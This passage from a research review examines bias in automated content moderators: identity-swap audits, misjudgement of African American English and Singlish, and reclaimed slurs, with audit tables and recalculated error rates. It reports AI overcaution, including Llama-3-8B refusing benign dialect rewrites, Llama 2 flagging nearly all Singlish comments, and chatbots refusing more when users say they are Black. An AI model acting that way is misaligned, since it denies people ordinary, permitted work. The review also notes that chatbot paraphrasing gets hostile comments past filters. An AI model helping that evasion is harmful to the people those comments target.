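| Google | 2.8–6.4 | 8.8–17.4 |
| Clarifai | 1.7–2.9 | 5.4–12.8 |

These are net changes, so they understate how many verdicts flipped. If 30 comments in 100 go from unsafe to safe and 10 go the other way, the table shows a 20-point change even though 40 verdicts flipped.

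After the rewrite, most flips at OpenAI, Perspective and Clarifai went from unsafe to safe. GPT-3.5 had often made the comments more polite. It turned "NASTY WOMAN" into "fierce woman", which is arguably a compliment, so a moderator would be right to change its verdict. The researchers checked 300 harmful comments by hand and judged that 35 had become harmless, including 16 of the 100 from Reddit. But OpenAI's endpoint kept its unsafe verdict for only 35% of the Reddit comments it had originally flagged. Softer content explains some of that drop, but probably not most of it.

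The result fits the weakness on implicit hate. A hostile person can ask any chatbot to make a message sound civil and has a good chance of getting it past the filter, while someone who writes bluntly or swears without malice gets flagged. A moderator this sensitive to wording may also react to the grammar and vocabulary of African American English (AAE).

### Is equal treatment the right standard?

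The swap tests are based on the assumption that a fair moderator gives the same verdict whichever group a sentence names. Fasching and Lelkes go further and call for benchmarks with consistent decision boundaries across demographic groups. They argue that people can't predict or trust moderation if identical statements get different verdicts.

One objection is that statements with the same grammar aren't always equally harmful. A slur against Black people is tied to a history of slavery and violence in a way that a slur against white people isn't. On this view, flagging the anti-Black slur at a lower score reflects a real difference. Hartmann and colleagues' definition of hate speech supports the objection. They define it as an act of discrimination that helps deny its targets equal opportunities and rights, so "destroy all women" and "destroy all men" needn't be equally hateful. They acknowledge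 that hostile pairs are hard to match, and they report results for hateful and harmless sentences separately.

The 125 groups that Fasching and Lelkes tested include both Nazis and Muslims. Few people want a moderator to protect the two equally, so some of the measured variation is what a sensible policy would produce.

However, the differences they and Hartmann's team found don't match the history of harm to each group in any obvious way. The services often missed attacks on disabled people, which they should have been especially alert to if they were compensating for past discrimination. The written policies don't call for these differences either. Llama Guard's hate category, for example, lists characteristics such as race and religion, and under that wording an attack on Christians breaks the same rule as an attack on Muslims. A platform may give some groups extra protection, but it should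 say so in its policy, where users can see it and testers can check it.

The dispute over equal treatment matters less for harmless text. Hartmann and colleagues found that identity terms changed scores more in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, partly because hateful sentences already score near the maximum. Most of the measured bias therefore affects harmless sentences, where equal treatment is easiest to defend, and the people most likely to lose posts are members of the group talking about themselves.

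For hostile text, especially slurs, comparing each verdict with a written policy makes more sense than requiring equal scores across groups. Replacing a slur with a neutral word changes the sentence's meaning, and no slur for a dominant group is an exact equivalent.

### Tests of newer models

All four general-purpose models that Fasching and Lelkes tested now have successors. The three audits also tested different versions of OpenAI's endpoint. Hartmann and colleagues list theirs as text-moderation-001, Achara and Chhabra used text-moderation-007, and Fasching and Lelkes used the later omni-moderation model. Changes between versions could explain some of the disagreement about OpenAI.

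The closest study to a 2026 repeat is by Wang and Song, who ran an identity-swap test on 24 and 25 September. They used 421 templates from HateCheck, a set of short test cases for hate-speech detectors. Each template exists in identical form for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants, and 325 are hateful while 96 are not. As described earlier, most of the gaps in false positives disappeared once every group appeared in the same sentences.

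That is encouraging, but it doesn't overturn the 2025 results. Wang and Song tested DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash, and only the first comes from a company whose models were in the earlier audits. With 96 harmless templates, one changed verdict moves a group's false positive rate by about one percentage point, so the test could miss small differences. HateCheck's sentences are short and mostly explicit, so they are easier to judge than the coded posts in SBIC. Nobody seems to have rerun any of the three audits on the current versions of the same services.

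## How do language-model moderators judge text written in dialect?

Language-model moderators often change their verdict when someone rewrites a sentence in dialect. In a 2026 test of 19 general-purpose models, 18 rated messages in African American English (AAE) as more toxic, on average, than the same messages in Standard American English (SAE). But most of the evidence comes from dialect text that a researcher, a conversion program or a language model produced, so it is a weak guide to how moderators treat posts that dialect speakers write themselves.

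A moderator can fail dialect speakers by flagging harmless posts for unfamiliar grammar or spelling, or by allowing attacks because it doesn't recognise a local slur. Many studies report only the share of changed verdicts or an overall accuracy score, neither of which separates the two errors.

### Naming the speaker or changing the dialect

In *Who Speaks Matters* (2024), Malik, Ng and colleagues tested whether signs of a speaker's ethnicity change how models classify hate speech. They started with 3,000 sentences from sites such as Twitter, 4chan and Reddit, of which people had labelled 600 hateful and 2,400 not hateful. They made two new versions of each sentence for each of five ethnicities: African American, British, Indian, Jamaican and Singaporean.

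One version stated the speaker's ethnicity and left the sentence unchanged, as in "The Indian person said, 'Let's go eat food today'". The other implied the ethnicity through dialect, as in "Chalo na, let's go eat some food today", where "chalo na" is Hindi for "let's go". The team had no parallel dialect data, so it prompted Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, to write the dialect versions. This produced 15,000 sentences of each kind.

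In May and June 2024, the researchers prompted four general-purpose models to label every sentence "hateful" or "not hateful". The table shows how often each model's label differed from the one it gave the original sentence. Each cell lists the figure for a named speaker first, then the figure for a dialect rewrite.

| Model | African American | British | Indian | Jamaican | Singaporean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
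| Llama-3-8B | 24.0% / 14.4% | 12.7% / 12.6% | 22.9% / 14.1% | 18.5% / 12.1% | 12.4% / 15.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 3.7% / 10.1% | 3.2% / 12.6% | 3.3% / 12.0% | 3.5% / 8.9% | 3.0% / 12.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 13.3% / 20.0% | 10.0% / 20.6% | 12.5% / 20.9% | 11.5% / 22.6% | 9.5% / 23.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.3% / 8.5% | 1.8% / 10.5% | 2.2% / 10.7% | 1.9% / 7.7% | 1.8% / 10.5% |

GPT-4-turbo changed its verdict on 2.33% of the 3,000 sentences (about 70) when the speaker was identified as African American, and on 8.53% (about 256) when the sentences were rewritten in African American English (AAE). It had classified 99% of the original sentences correctly, so few of these changes could have been corrections. If the rewrites kept the original meaning, the model misjudged at least 7% of the AAE versions.

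The flips went in a similar direction to the earlier classifiers' errors. When a model had judged the original harmless, it was more likely to flip to hateful on the African American or Jamaican version than on the others.

Malik and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which error was more common. Their introduction reports that verdicts changed in a higher percentage of sentences originally judged harmless, but their results section reports that GPT-4-turbo and Llama-3-70B mostly kept their harmless verdicts and often changed hateful ones to "not hateful". Both could be true if one refers to counts and the other to rates, because the data contains four times as many harmless sentences as hateful ones. If the results section is right about rates, the main risk with the larger models is that they miss hate written in dialect.

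### Instability or racial bias?

These flips are clearer evidence of instability than of racial bias. British English flipped more verdicts than AAE in three of the four models, including GPT-4-turbo, where it flipped 10.47% (about 314 sentences). If prejudice against Black speakers caused most of the flips, AAE should have produced more.

Llama-3-8B also sometimes changed the meaning when rewriting text in dialect. One original sentence expressed a wish to shoot children. The British version opened with "Blimey, mate" and proposed "a good ol' fashioned British bashing" instead. Llama-3-8B, also acting as the classifier, labeled the original hateful and the British version not hateful. The rewrite still describes violence, but it is milder than the original, so the dialect may not have caused the change in label.

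Some of the AAE rewrites are caricatures. One turns "I would put it back in after the procedure" into a much longer sentence with "fo sho", "ya hear me?" and a complaint about having no time for "no mess". The model labelled it hateful. The grammar may have triggered that label, but so may the added impatience or the exaggerated spelling, which can look like mockery of Black speech.

Malik and colleagues describe themselves as native speakers of the dialects and say the random samples they checked were mostly reasonable. An independent check would be more convincing. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black American annotators rated AAE passages without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. One question was whether the text read like someone mocking AAE. Asking the same question about the Llama-3-8B rewrites could identify caricatures before anyone tested a moderator on them.

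Llama-3-8B returned a refusal instead of a rewrite in 372 cases, or 2.5% of the dialect set. A refusal contains no hate, so a moderator should label it "not hateful" even if the original sentence was hateful. If these refusals stayed in the test and were spread evenly across dialects, they could account for up to 2.5 percentage points of each dialect's flip rate.

The study also lacked a paraphrase control, so the 8.53% combines the effect of AAE with the effect of rewording. The rewording effect can be large. Achara and Chhabra found that rewriting text with GPT-3.5 changed many verdicts from commercial services.

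The versions with a named speaker avoid most of these problems because they differ only in the speaker's ethnicity. They also contain the study's strongest sign of unequal treatment. Naming an African American speaker changed about 721 of Llama-3-8B's verdicts, while naming a British speaker changed about 382. For GPT-4-turbo, the counts were 70 and 55. These counts don't show the direction in which the verdicts changed.

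The results apply only to prompted moderators. Malik and colleagues tried Llama Guard in preliminary experiments, but it returned refusals that they couldn't analyse.

### Newer models and matched AAE messages

A more recent test does show a direction of bias. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models 20 short messages, each in an SAE and an AAE version with the same content. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. The AAE versions used documented features of the dialect, such as habitual "be", missing linking verbs and "ain't". Each model answered yes-or-no questions about every message, including whether it was toxic and whether it expressed anger, and repeated each task 50 times.

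On average, the models answered "toxic" 9.1 percentage points more often for AAE, and 18 of the 19 models showed a difference in that direction. All 19 were more likely to judge the AAE versions angry, by 15.3 points on average, and the difference was statistically significant for nine of them. The toxicity question closely resembles what an operator asks a prompted moderator, so the toxicity result is the most direct evidence that recent models may over-moderate AAE.

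All 19 models judged the same 20 pairs, so the evidence is narrower than the number of models might suggest. A gap of 9.1 points equals fewer than two messages out of 20, so a few AAE versions that happened to sound harsher could have pushed every model in the same direction. Running each task 50 times doesn't solve this problem, because it adds no new messages. The test also had no paraphrase control, and the AAE came from a list of features instead of from people's posts.

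In a separate experiment, Törnberg changed only the first name in short biographies. Of the 19 models, 18 gave more "aggressive" ratings to texts with names typical of Black Americans, but the average increase was only 1.2 points. When rating whether someone seemed hireable, the models favoured Black names by 3.1 points but marked AAE down by 30.5. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the biases that are easiest to check, such as different treatment of names, but not those associated with dialect.

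For the three stronger models in the study by Malik and colleagues, naming an ethnicity similarly flipped fewer verdicts than using a dialect. If this holds for moderators in general, a moderator could pass every identity-swap test in the previous section and still treat AAE speakers unfairly.

Dialect doesn't always make a model stricter. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two open-weight chatbots almost never refused requests phrased in AAE or Singapore English, but refused more often when a user claimed to be Black. The study measured refusals to answer rather than moderation verdicts, but its results suggest that unfamiliar wording can also make a safety system less cautious.

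### Toxicity judges across 60 language varieties

*Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) tested language models as judges of toxicity in 60 varieties from ten groups of languages. It began with the statements in ToxiGen that people had rated for toxicity. Multi-VALUE, the rule-based program described earlier, converted them into ten English dialects, and other software translated them into varieties of Arabic, Finnish, Bengali and other languages. The only natural speech came from one Bengali speaker in Dhaka, who recorded the statements in his or her own words.

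The judges were three small general-purpose models: Aya-23, Phi-3 Mini and a compressed version of Mistral NeMo. Each received a written scale and rated every statement from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely toxic). Faisal and colleagues then compared each model's accuracy on a standard variety with its accuracy on the related dialects:

Dialectal consistency = 1 − mean of |accuracy on the standard variety − accuracy on each dialect|

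The overall consistency scores were 98.5% for Aya-23, 98.4% for Phi-3 and 91.8% for NeMo. High scores are easy to get on this measure because it compares total accuracy instead of individual verdicts. Suppose a model judges 60 of 100 statements correctly in SAE and 60 of the same 100 correctly in AAE. Its consistency is 100%, even if it judges only 20 correctly in both dialects. The flip rate would measure this disagreement.

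A model can also score well on consistency by being about equally inaccurate on the standard language and its dialects. With its ratings grouped into three levels, Aya-23 was right 45.6% of the time on standard Finnish and between about 43% and 46% of the time on the Finnish dialects, so its consistency for Finnish was 99.0%. NeMo was more accurate on standard Finnish, at 53.7%, but fell to between about 37% and 44% on the dialects, so its consistency was 87.5%.

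The accuracy figures for English are more informative. With the same three levels, AAE lowered Aya-23's accuracy by 4.1 percentage points, from 61.2% to 57.1%, its worst result for any of the ten dialects. NeMo's accuracy also fell by 4.1 points, from 63.5% to 59.4%. Singapore English lowered Aya-23's accuracy by 2.1 points and NeMo's by 5.2.

These losses don't show whether the models overestimated or underestimated the toxicity of dialect. They are small compared with the models' errors on standard English. Averaged over all the varieties, each model matched the human ratings only about half the time, so none would be a reliable moderator even for people who never write in dialect.

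Faisal and colleagues also asked the models whether dialectal wording had affected their judgement. On average, the models reported some effect for 23% of the standard English statements and 62% of those in a dialect from the south-eastern United States. But each model saw only one version of a statement at a time, so it could not compare the two. The answers are better evidence that the models recognised dialect than that dialect changed their ratings.

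### Disinformation detectors and 50 English dialects

The broadest test of English dialects, *DIA-HARM* (Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026), mainly concerns disinformation. The researchers took true and false claims from nine existing collections on subjects such as politics, health and social-media rumours, and used Multi-VALUE to convert them into 50 dialects, including varieties of AAE. This gave them 194,960 texts. A flag in this test means that a detector judged a claim false, whereas a toxicity flag concerns how a text treats people.

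The team tested 16 detectors, none of which was a guard model. It trained ten for the task, all older neural networks or encoder models such as BERT, which classify text but don't generate it. The other six were general-purpose language models given only a prompt.

Lucas and colleagues measured performance with F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations the detector catches. Most detectors trained only on SAE lost 1.4 to 3.6 points when human-written claims were converted into dialect, and the prompted models lost more.

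| Prompted model | F1 on dialect | Change from SAE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.3% | −11.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.2% | −20.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 48.4% | −27.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.6% | −11.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 22.1% | −11.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.2% | −1.9 |

The three weakest models scored below 40% even on SAE, so dialect is mostly not the cause of their low scores on dialect texts. Some models also declined to give a verdict on as many as 98% of the dialect texts. The results for Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are more informative because both models scored above 87% on SAE. But both are small, and their results may not apply to the larger models that companies now use for moderation.

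Unlike the studies above, *DIA-HARM* reports the two kinds of error separately. The prompted models called more true claims false in all 48 dialects in that part of the analysis, with an average increase of 8.3 percentage points. On human-written claims, most detectors trained on SAE instead missed more disinformation in 33 of the 50 dialects, although their average miss rate rose by only 1.4 points. A platform that replaced a trained detector with a prompted model might therefore catch more false claims from dialect speakers but also suppress more true ones.

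The team analysed 31,189 errors that appeared only after conversion into dialect, of which 27,020 were false positives and 4,169 were misses. Twitter posts made up a third of the test data but produced 72% of the false positives, so short, informal posts seem especially vulnerable. The detectors were more than 95% confident in 81% of the false positives, so raising the threshold would have removed few of them.

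At least one published miss rate is doubtful. *DIA-HARM* reports that Mistral-7B missed 99.3% of the disinformation in dialect, but also gives the model an F1 score of 78.3%. That score is an average over true and false claims, so a detector with that miss rate couldn't score above about 51%. The prompted models' figures for human-written and AI-written claims are also identical, which suggests that they describe a single combined result.

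The quality of the dialect text is also a concern. Multi-VALUE turned "will join forces" into "finna join forces", which is recognisable as AAE, but it also produced "Our democracys are". The researchers checked the converted texts against a reference work on English dialects. The texts mostly kept their meaning, but their average scores for correct features were low, at about 0.20 for human-written claims and 0.10 for AI-written ones.

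Lucas and colleagues argue that their results are a lower bound, because natural dialect differs from SAE in vocabulary and style as well as grammar. That is plausible, but detectors may also handle real posts better than artificial sentences. Maltese, Australian and south-eastern English lowered scores most, so stigma alone doesn't explain the size of the drop. The British results from Malik and colleagues also show this.

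### Harm missed in Singlish

*LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) studies the moderation of Singlish, an English-based creole that grew out of contact with languages such as Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Foo and Khoo, who work for GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, collected real comments from the Singaporean forum HardwareZone and from Reddit communities about Singapore. They used the comments to build a local moderation classifier, also called LionGuard, and to compare it with existing systems.

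Foo and Khoo's dataset had 138,000 comments, half of which came from threads on controversial subjects or contained offensive words. GPT-3.5-turbo, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 labelled the comments, and the main test used only those on which all three agreed. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, as Inan and colleagues had done for Llama Guard. LionGuard scored 0.819, OpenAI's moderation endpoint 0.675, Perspective 0.588 and Llama Guard 0.459.

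Llama Guard came last on Singlish, although it had beaten OpenAI's endpoint and Perspective on the ToxicChat prompts. Dialect explains only part of this reversal, because most of the comments labelled unsafe were in a "toxic" category that covered rudeness and swearing, which Llama Guard's policy doesn't prohibit. All three established systems had trouble with hateful comments, which all the policies cover, but their scores were much closer. OpenAI's endpoint scored 0.228, Perspective 0.212 and Llama Guard 0.190, compared with 0.480 for LionGuard.

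One reason is local vocabulary. "Ceca", for example, is a Singlish slur for Indian nationals, taken from the initials of a trade agreement between Singapore and India. Nothing in standard English marks it as an insult. In the examples that Foo and Khoo examined, the established systems missed such terms but did better when a comment contained an offensive English word.

OpenAI's endpoint erred mainly by missing unsafe comments. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 56% of them, and 74% of its flags were correct. LionGuard, the local system, caught 81%, but only 63% of its flags were correct. For every 100 unsafe comments, the endpoint therefore missed 44 and wrongly flagged about 20 harmless ones, while LionGuard missed 19 and wrongly flagged about 48.

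A prompted moderator, Llama 2 Chat, made the opposite mistake and flagged too much. Foo and Khoo tested it on 200 difficult comments, 143 of them unsafe, while choosing models to label the data. Their prompt identified the text as Singlish and explained common slang, but Llama 2 still marked nearly every comment unsafe, and changing the prompt didn't help. Its precision (the share of flags that were correct) was 73.0%, barely above the 71.5% it would have got by flagging all 200. Claude 2 reached 96.7% with the same prompt, so a model could moderate Singlish without over-flagging it. Llama 2 might have been just as strict with difficult comments in standard English.

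The main comparison favours LionGuard because its training and test labels came from the same three models. Foo and Khoo also paid 95 people who understood Singlish to label 11,997 of the comments, with three people labelling each comment. All three people agreed on whether a comment was safe only 52.9% of the time. When the three people agreed with one another and so did the three models, the people and the models gave the same answer 94.1% of the time. This supports the labels for clear cases but not for ambiguous ones, where a moderator is most likely to misjudge dialect.

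In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested newer systems, including Llama Guard 4. The table shows F1 scores on the Singlish portions of two public test sets. One of them, RabakBench, uses the same safety categories as LionGuard 2, which gives that system an advantage.

| System | RabakBench | SGHateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1% | 98.8% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 69.6% | 82.2% |
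| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.0% | 76.8% |
| OpenAI endpoint | 64.0% | 89.6% |
| Google Model Armor | 62.5% | 81.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.6% | 68.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 55.2% | 85.9% |

Llama Guard 4 did better than Llama Guard 3 on RabakBench but much worse on SGHateCheck, so the newer version isn't clearly better at moderating Singlish. A low F1 score could come from missing harmful text, flagging harmless text or both, so these scores can't show whether either version wrongly blocks Singlish speakers. They also can't isolate the effect of dialect, because the tests have no matching sentences in standard English.

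In a smaller experiment, Tan and colleagues isolated one possible cause by randomly changing capital letters, punctuation and spelling in the RabakBench comments without changing the dialect. OpenAI's score fell from 64.0% to 52.2%, while LionGuard 2 lost only 1.5 points. Dialect writers on social media often spell words as they pronounce them, so some of the apparent effect of dialect could come from unfamiliar spelling.

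### The missing test on natural AAE

A limited search of preprints up to October 2026 found no comparable study of AAE that ran a guard model on naturally occurring posts and compared its verdicts with labels from AAE speakers. There is therefore no reliable estimate of how often Llama Guard or any other guard model wrongly flags AAE or misses abuse written in it.

The closest substitutes are Ghimire and Resende's study, which used natural AAE but tested earlier classifiers, and *Watch Your Language* (2023), which examined GPT-4's mistakes on real comments but didn't sort them by dialect. In 34 of 100 comments that GPT-4 had wrongly flagged as toxic, swearing, slurs or stereotypes seemed to have triggered the flag. One comment used the "-a" spelling of the n-word in remarking that someone wore jean shorts, and GPT-4 flagged it for "derogatory racial slurs". This suggests that the problem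 Davidson and colleagues found with that word in 2019 persisted in at least one prompted moderator, but a single comment can't show how common it was.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, published in October 2026, still cites the 2019 findings of Sap and Davidson as its main evidence that automated systems penalise AAE. Its own experiment tests five open systems, including two guard models, and compares eleven languages rather than English dialects.

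That experiment does show why a test on AAE should measure both false positives and false negatives. When the researchers counted only false positives, the language a system understood worst could look the most fairly treated. A guard model might likewise have a low false positive rate on AAE and still leave its speakers exposed to abuse. Lowering the model's sensitivity so that it flags fewer harmless AAE posts could make that exposure worse.

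*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* studied dialect bias in language models rather than moderation, but its examples could be adapted to test moderators. Three native AAE speakers on the research team checked 2,000 examples based on real tweets, without seeing any model's output. For a moderation test, AAE speakers would need to label the examples under the same written policy as the guard model, and the sample would need enough real abuse to measure how often the model misses it.

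## Can moderators tell a reclaimed slur from an insult?

Moderators often can't tell a reclaimed slur from an insult. People reclaim a slur when they use it without contempt for a group they belong to. In a 2024 test, GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless posts whose wording showed that the author belonged to the group. Tests from 2026 found similar problems with racial slurs and newer models, although the people who labelled the posts in those tests often disagreed about them.

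The audit of commercial services described earlier listed reclaimed slurs among the causes of false positives, but it didn't measure how often a service flags them. Measuring this requires posts that contain reclaimed slurs, labeled by people in the groups those slurs target.

### Eight slurs in 109 posts

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues built the QueerReclaimLex dataset for *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024). They started with 3 million tweets by about 3,000 users who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. From these they picked posts that Detoxify rated highly toxic but that might have used a slur harmlessly.

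The team replaced the slur in each post with a blank to make 109 templates, then filled each blank with eight words in turn, making 872 posts. The words ranged from "queer", which many people no longer consider an insult, to harsh slurs for trans women. For example, the tweet "Dear GOD I wish I had another queer coworker" became eight posts that differed only in that word.

Six gender-queer annotators (a term that here covers trans and non-binary people) labelled the posts, two to each post. They first assumed that the author belonged to the group the slur refers to (in-group), and then that the author didn't (out-group). They judged 15.5% of the posts harmful from an in-group author and 82.4% from an out-group author.

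The definition of harm explains part of that gap. It lists nine ways for an out-group author to cause harm, such as using a slur pejoratively or stereotyping a minority. Only two criteria apply to all authors, which are making someone reasonably fear injury and defending an oppressive system such as sexism. An annotator who followed the definition literally would not label most insults between members of the same group as harmful.

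The annotators still marked some in-group posts as harmful, mostly when the author aimed the slur at someone else. They never did so when the author was recalling a time someone used a slur. They were also more lenient with out-group authors who quoted a slur, discussed it or objected to it.

The two annotators agreed on 83% of the posts when they assumed an in-group author and 69.5% when they assumed an out-group author. Dorn and colleagues removed 88 cases in which one annotator said "harmful" and the other "not harmful". Removing them made the labels more reliable but probably also made the test easier than real moderation.

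### The effect of stating the author's group

Dorn and colleagues tested two earlier classifiers, Detoxify and Perspective, and three language models: GPT-3.5, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, and Mistral. They gave the language models three prompts:

- **Policy alone.** The prompt defined harm, explained the terms "ingroup" and "outgroup", and asked for a harm score between 0 and 1.
- **Group stated.** The prompt also said who had written the post, as in "An ingroup member wrote the following post."
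- **Worked examples.** The prompt stated the author's group and added four sample posts, each with its author's group, a line of reasoning and a score.

In one worked example, a post describes a customer who doesn't want to pay for her coffee because a "transvestite" is serving her. The post gets a score of 0 because, according to the reasoning, its author is trans and is describing a moment when they had cause to be afraid, but the post itself doesn't frighten anyone.

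The table shows the F1 scores. The classifiers can't take instructions, so they have one score for each assumption about the author.

| System | In-group: policy alone | In-group: group stated | In-group: worked examples | Out-group: policy alone | Out-group: group stated | Out-group: worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
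| Mistral | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Detoxify | 0.25 | – | – | 0.59 | – | – |
| Perspective | 0.33 | – | – | 0.41 | – | – |

For in-group authors, stating the group in the prompt raised GPT-3.5's score by 0.08 and barely changed LLaMA 2's and Mistral's. The worked examples helped GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 more, but lowered Mistral's score. They also undid GPT-3.5's gain on out-group posts, where it caught only 53% of the harmful ones, down from 80% when the prompt only stated the group.

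The much higher out-group scores aren't comparable with the in-group scores because far more of the out-group posts were harmful. Going by the annotators' percentages, a program that flagged every post would score about 0.27 for in-group authors and 0.90 for out-group authors. With the policy alone, GPT-3.5 did only slightly better than that program on in-group posts, and no system matched the program on out-group posts.

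Dorn and colleagues suggest that the models treat everyone as an out-group author. That fits the in-group results, where only 18% of GPT-3.5's flags were correct. But when given only the policy, the three models missed between 36% and 68% of the posts that were harmful from an out-group author. Models that treated every author as out-group would have caught more of these posts.

### False positives on clearly in-group posts

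In 464 of the posts, both annotators thought the wording showed that the author belonged to the group. One such post says that not all members of the group "do coding and stuff" and continues with "some of us". The models' F1 scores on these posts never exceeded 0.24, and Dorn and colleagues concluded that the models do worst where the signs of the author's membership are clearest.

The false positive rate gives a different picture. The study doesn't report it, but the other published figures are enough for an estimate. Every system's recall (the share of harmful posts caught) is close to a multiple of one fifteenth, which implies 15 harmful posts and 449 harmless ones. With the policy alone, GPT-3.5 caught 93% of the harmful posts, or 14 of them, and only 5% of its flags were correct. It must have flagged about 280 posts in total, 266 of them wrongly:

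False positive rate = 266 ÷ 449 ≈ 59%

The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

| System | Policy alone | Group stated | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 59% | 35% | unclear |
| LLaMA 2 | 45% | 45% | 15% |
| Mistral | 28% | 11% | 5% |
| Detoxify | 48% | – | – |
| Perspective | 18% | – | – |

These results are approximate because they are calculated from rounded figures. The published F1 scores suggest that the 59% for GPT-3.5 and the 48% for Detoxify could each be about five points too high. GPT-3.5's precision and F1 with worked examples are inconsistent, so that cell has no estimate.

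Telling the model who wrote the post cut GPT-3.5's false positives by about two fifths and Mistral's by more than half, but didn't change LLaMA 2's. Adding worked examples then reduced LLaMA 2's rate to a third of what it had been. Much of this improvement doesn't show up in the F1 scores because they also count missed harmful posts, and Mistral flagged fewer posts of every kind. With worked examples it missed ten of the 15 harmful posts, compared with four under the policy alone. Fifteen posts are too few to measure the misses precisely, but a platform would want to know about this trade-off before copying the prompt.

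The estimates also cast doubt on the conclusion that clear signs of in-group authorship make the models perform worse. Only 3% of the posts with such signs were harmful, and when harmful posts are rare, even a moderate false positive rate produces a very low F1. If 15.5% had been harmful, GPT-3.5's error rates would have given it an F1 of about 0.36, slightly higher than its 0.31 on all the in-group posts. The models failed to make good use of phrases like "some of us", but there is no sign that such phrases made them stricter.

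Cohen (2024), in *Flagged for Being Queer*, a news article from the researchers' university, reported that in some cases the models were "right less than 24% of the time". That misreads the F1 score. The 0.24 belongs to Mistral with worked examples, which by the estimates above judged about 93% of the clearly in-group posts correctly. (A program that flagged nothing would have been right 97% of the time.)

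When the five systems received no information about a post's author, Perspective had the lowest false positive rate. It also missed about eight of the 15 harmful posts, so it may just have been more lenient. Detoxify's rate is probably inflated, because Dorn and colleagues chose the original posts partly for their high Detoxify scores. Still, replacing Perspective with GPT-3.5 and a written policy would have roughly tripled the number of harmless in-group posts flagged.

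### How much of the score comes from the slur

A moderator that reacts mainly to the slur will give similar scores to every post that contains it, whatever the rest of the post says. Dorn and colleagues tested for this with a linear regression that predicted each model's harm score from the slur alone:

Predicted score = baseline + adjustment for the slur in the post

R² is the share of the variation in scores that this formula explains. It would be 1 if a model gave 0.9 to every post with one slur and 0.3 to every post with another, and close to 0 if the choice of slur didn't affect its scores. Each template appears with the same eight words, so differences between templates can't produce a high R².

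The choice of slur explained at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' labels, but at least 19% of the variation in each language model's scores when the prompt contained only the policy. All three models gave their highest scores to posts containing the f-word (a slur for gay men) or one of two slurs for trans women. The slur itself therefore affected the models' scores much more than the annotators' labels, though most of the variation still came from other factors.

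R² fell when the prompt stated the author's group, and again when it included worked examples. Dorn and colleagues take this as evidence that extra context makes a model rely less on the slur. That is plausible, but R² would also fall if a longer prompt made the scores more erratic. The lower false positive rates suggest that at least some of the change was a real improvement.

The templates limit all of these results. Some slurs don't fit every sentence, and a speaker who uses one of the eight words may never use another. Of the four annotators who described themselves, all identified with "queer" but only one identified with the harshest slur for trans people, so the labels for that word come partly from people who don't use it for themselves.

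### Racial slurs and disagreement within groups

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) collected 300 posts with their original slurs, mostly from Twitter or existing hate-speech datasets. A third contained the n-word, a third the f-word and a third the b-word. The 21 annotators were Black, LGBTQIA+ or women, and each labelled posts containing a slur that their own community had reclaimed. They said whether they would want a moderator to report each post as hate speech, first if the author belonged to that community and then if the author did not.

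The team compared these answers with Perspective's score for attacks on identity. For each post, they took the difference between that score and the share of annotators who would report the post, then averaged the differences. A smaller average means closer agreement.

| Slur | Average gap, in-group author assumed | Average gap, out-group author assumed |
|---|---|---|
| N-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| F-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
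| B-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Perspective's scores for posts containing the n-word matched what Black annotators wanted when the poster wasn't Black, but were far from what they wanted when the poster was Black. Every post with the word scored at least 0.40. There was almost no such difference for the b-word, perhaps because people of all genders now use it casually and it appears in restaurant names.

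Some of the largest gaps involved text that requires cultural knowledge to understand. For example, Perspective gave high scores to a post about smoking 20 "f*gs" (British slang for cigarettes) and to a paraphrase of a song by the rapper Noname.

The annotators also disagreed. Chance and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20 for all three slurs when annotators judged whether to report a post by an in-group author. When they judged whether a post used the slur in a reclaimed way, it was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. Dorn's annotators agreed much more often, probably because Dorn and colleagues had picked posts that already looked harmless.

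### Tests of newer systems

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used the same 300 posts to test eight newer systems alongside Perspective. Four were general-purpose models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and a model trained on the WildChat conversations. The other four were Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and WildGuard, a guard model from the research institute AllenAI.

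The general-purpose models had to label each slur "reclaimed" or "derogatory". Guard models can't give these labels, so the researchers counted a flag as "derogatory" and a pass as "reclaimed". This is a rough substitute, because a post that uses a slur affectionately can still be flagged for breaking a different rule.

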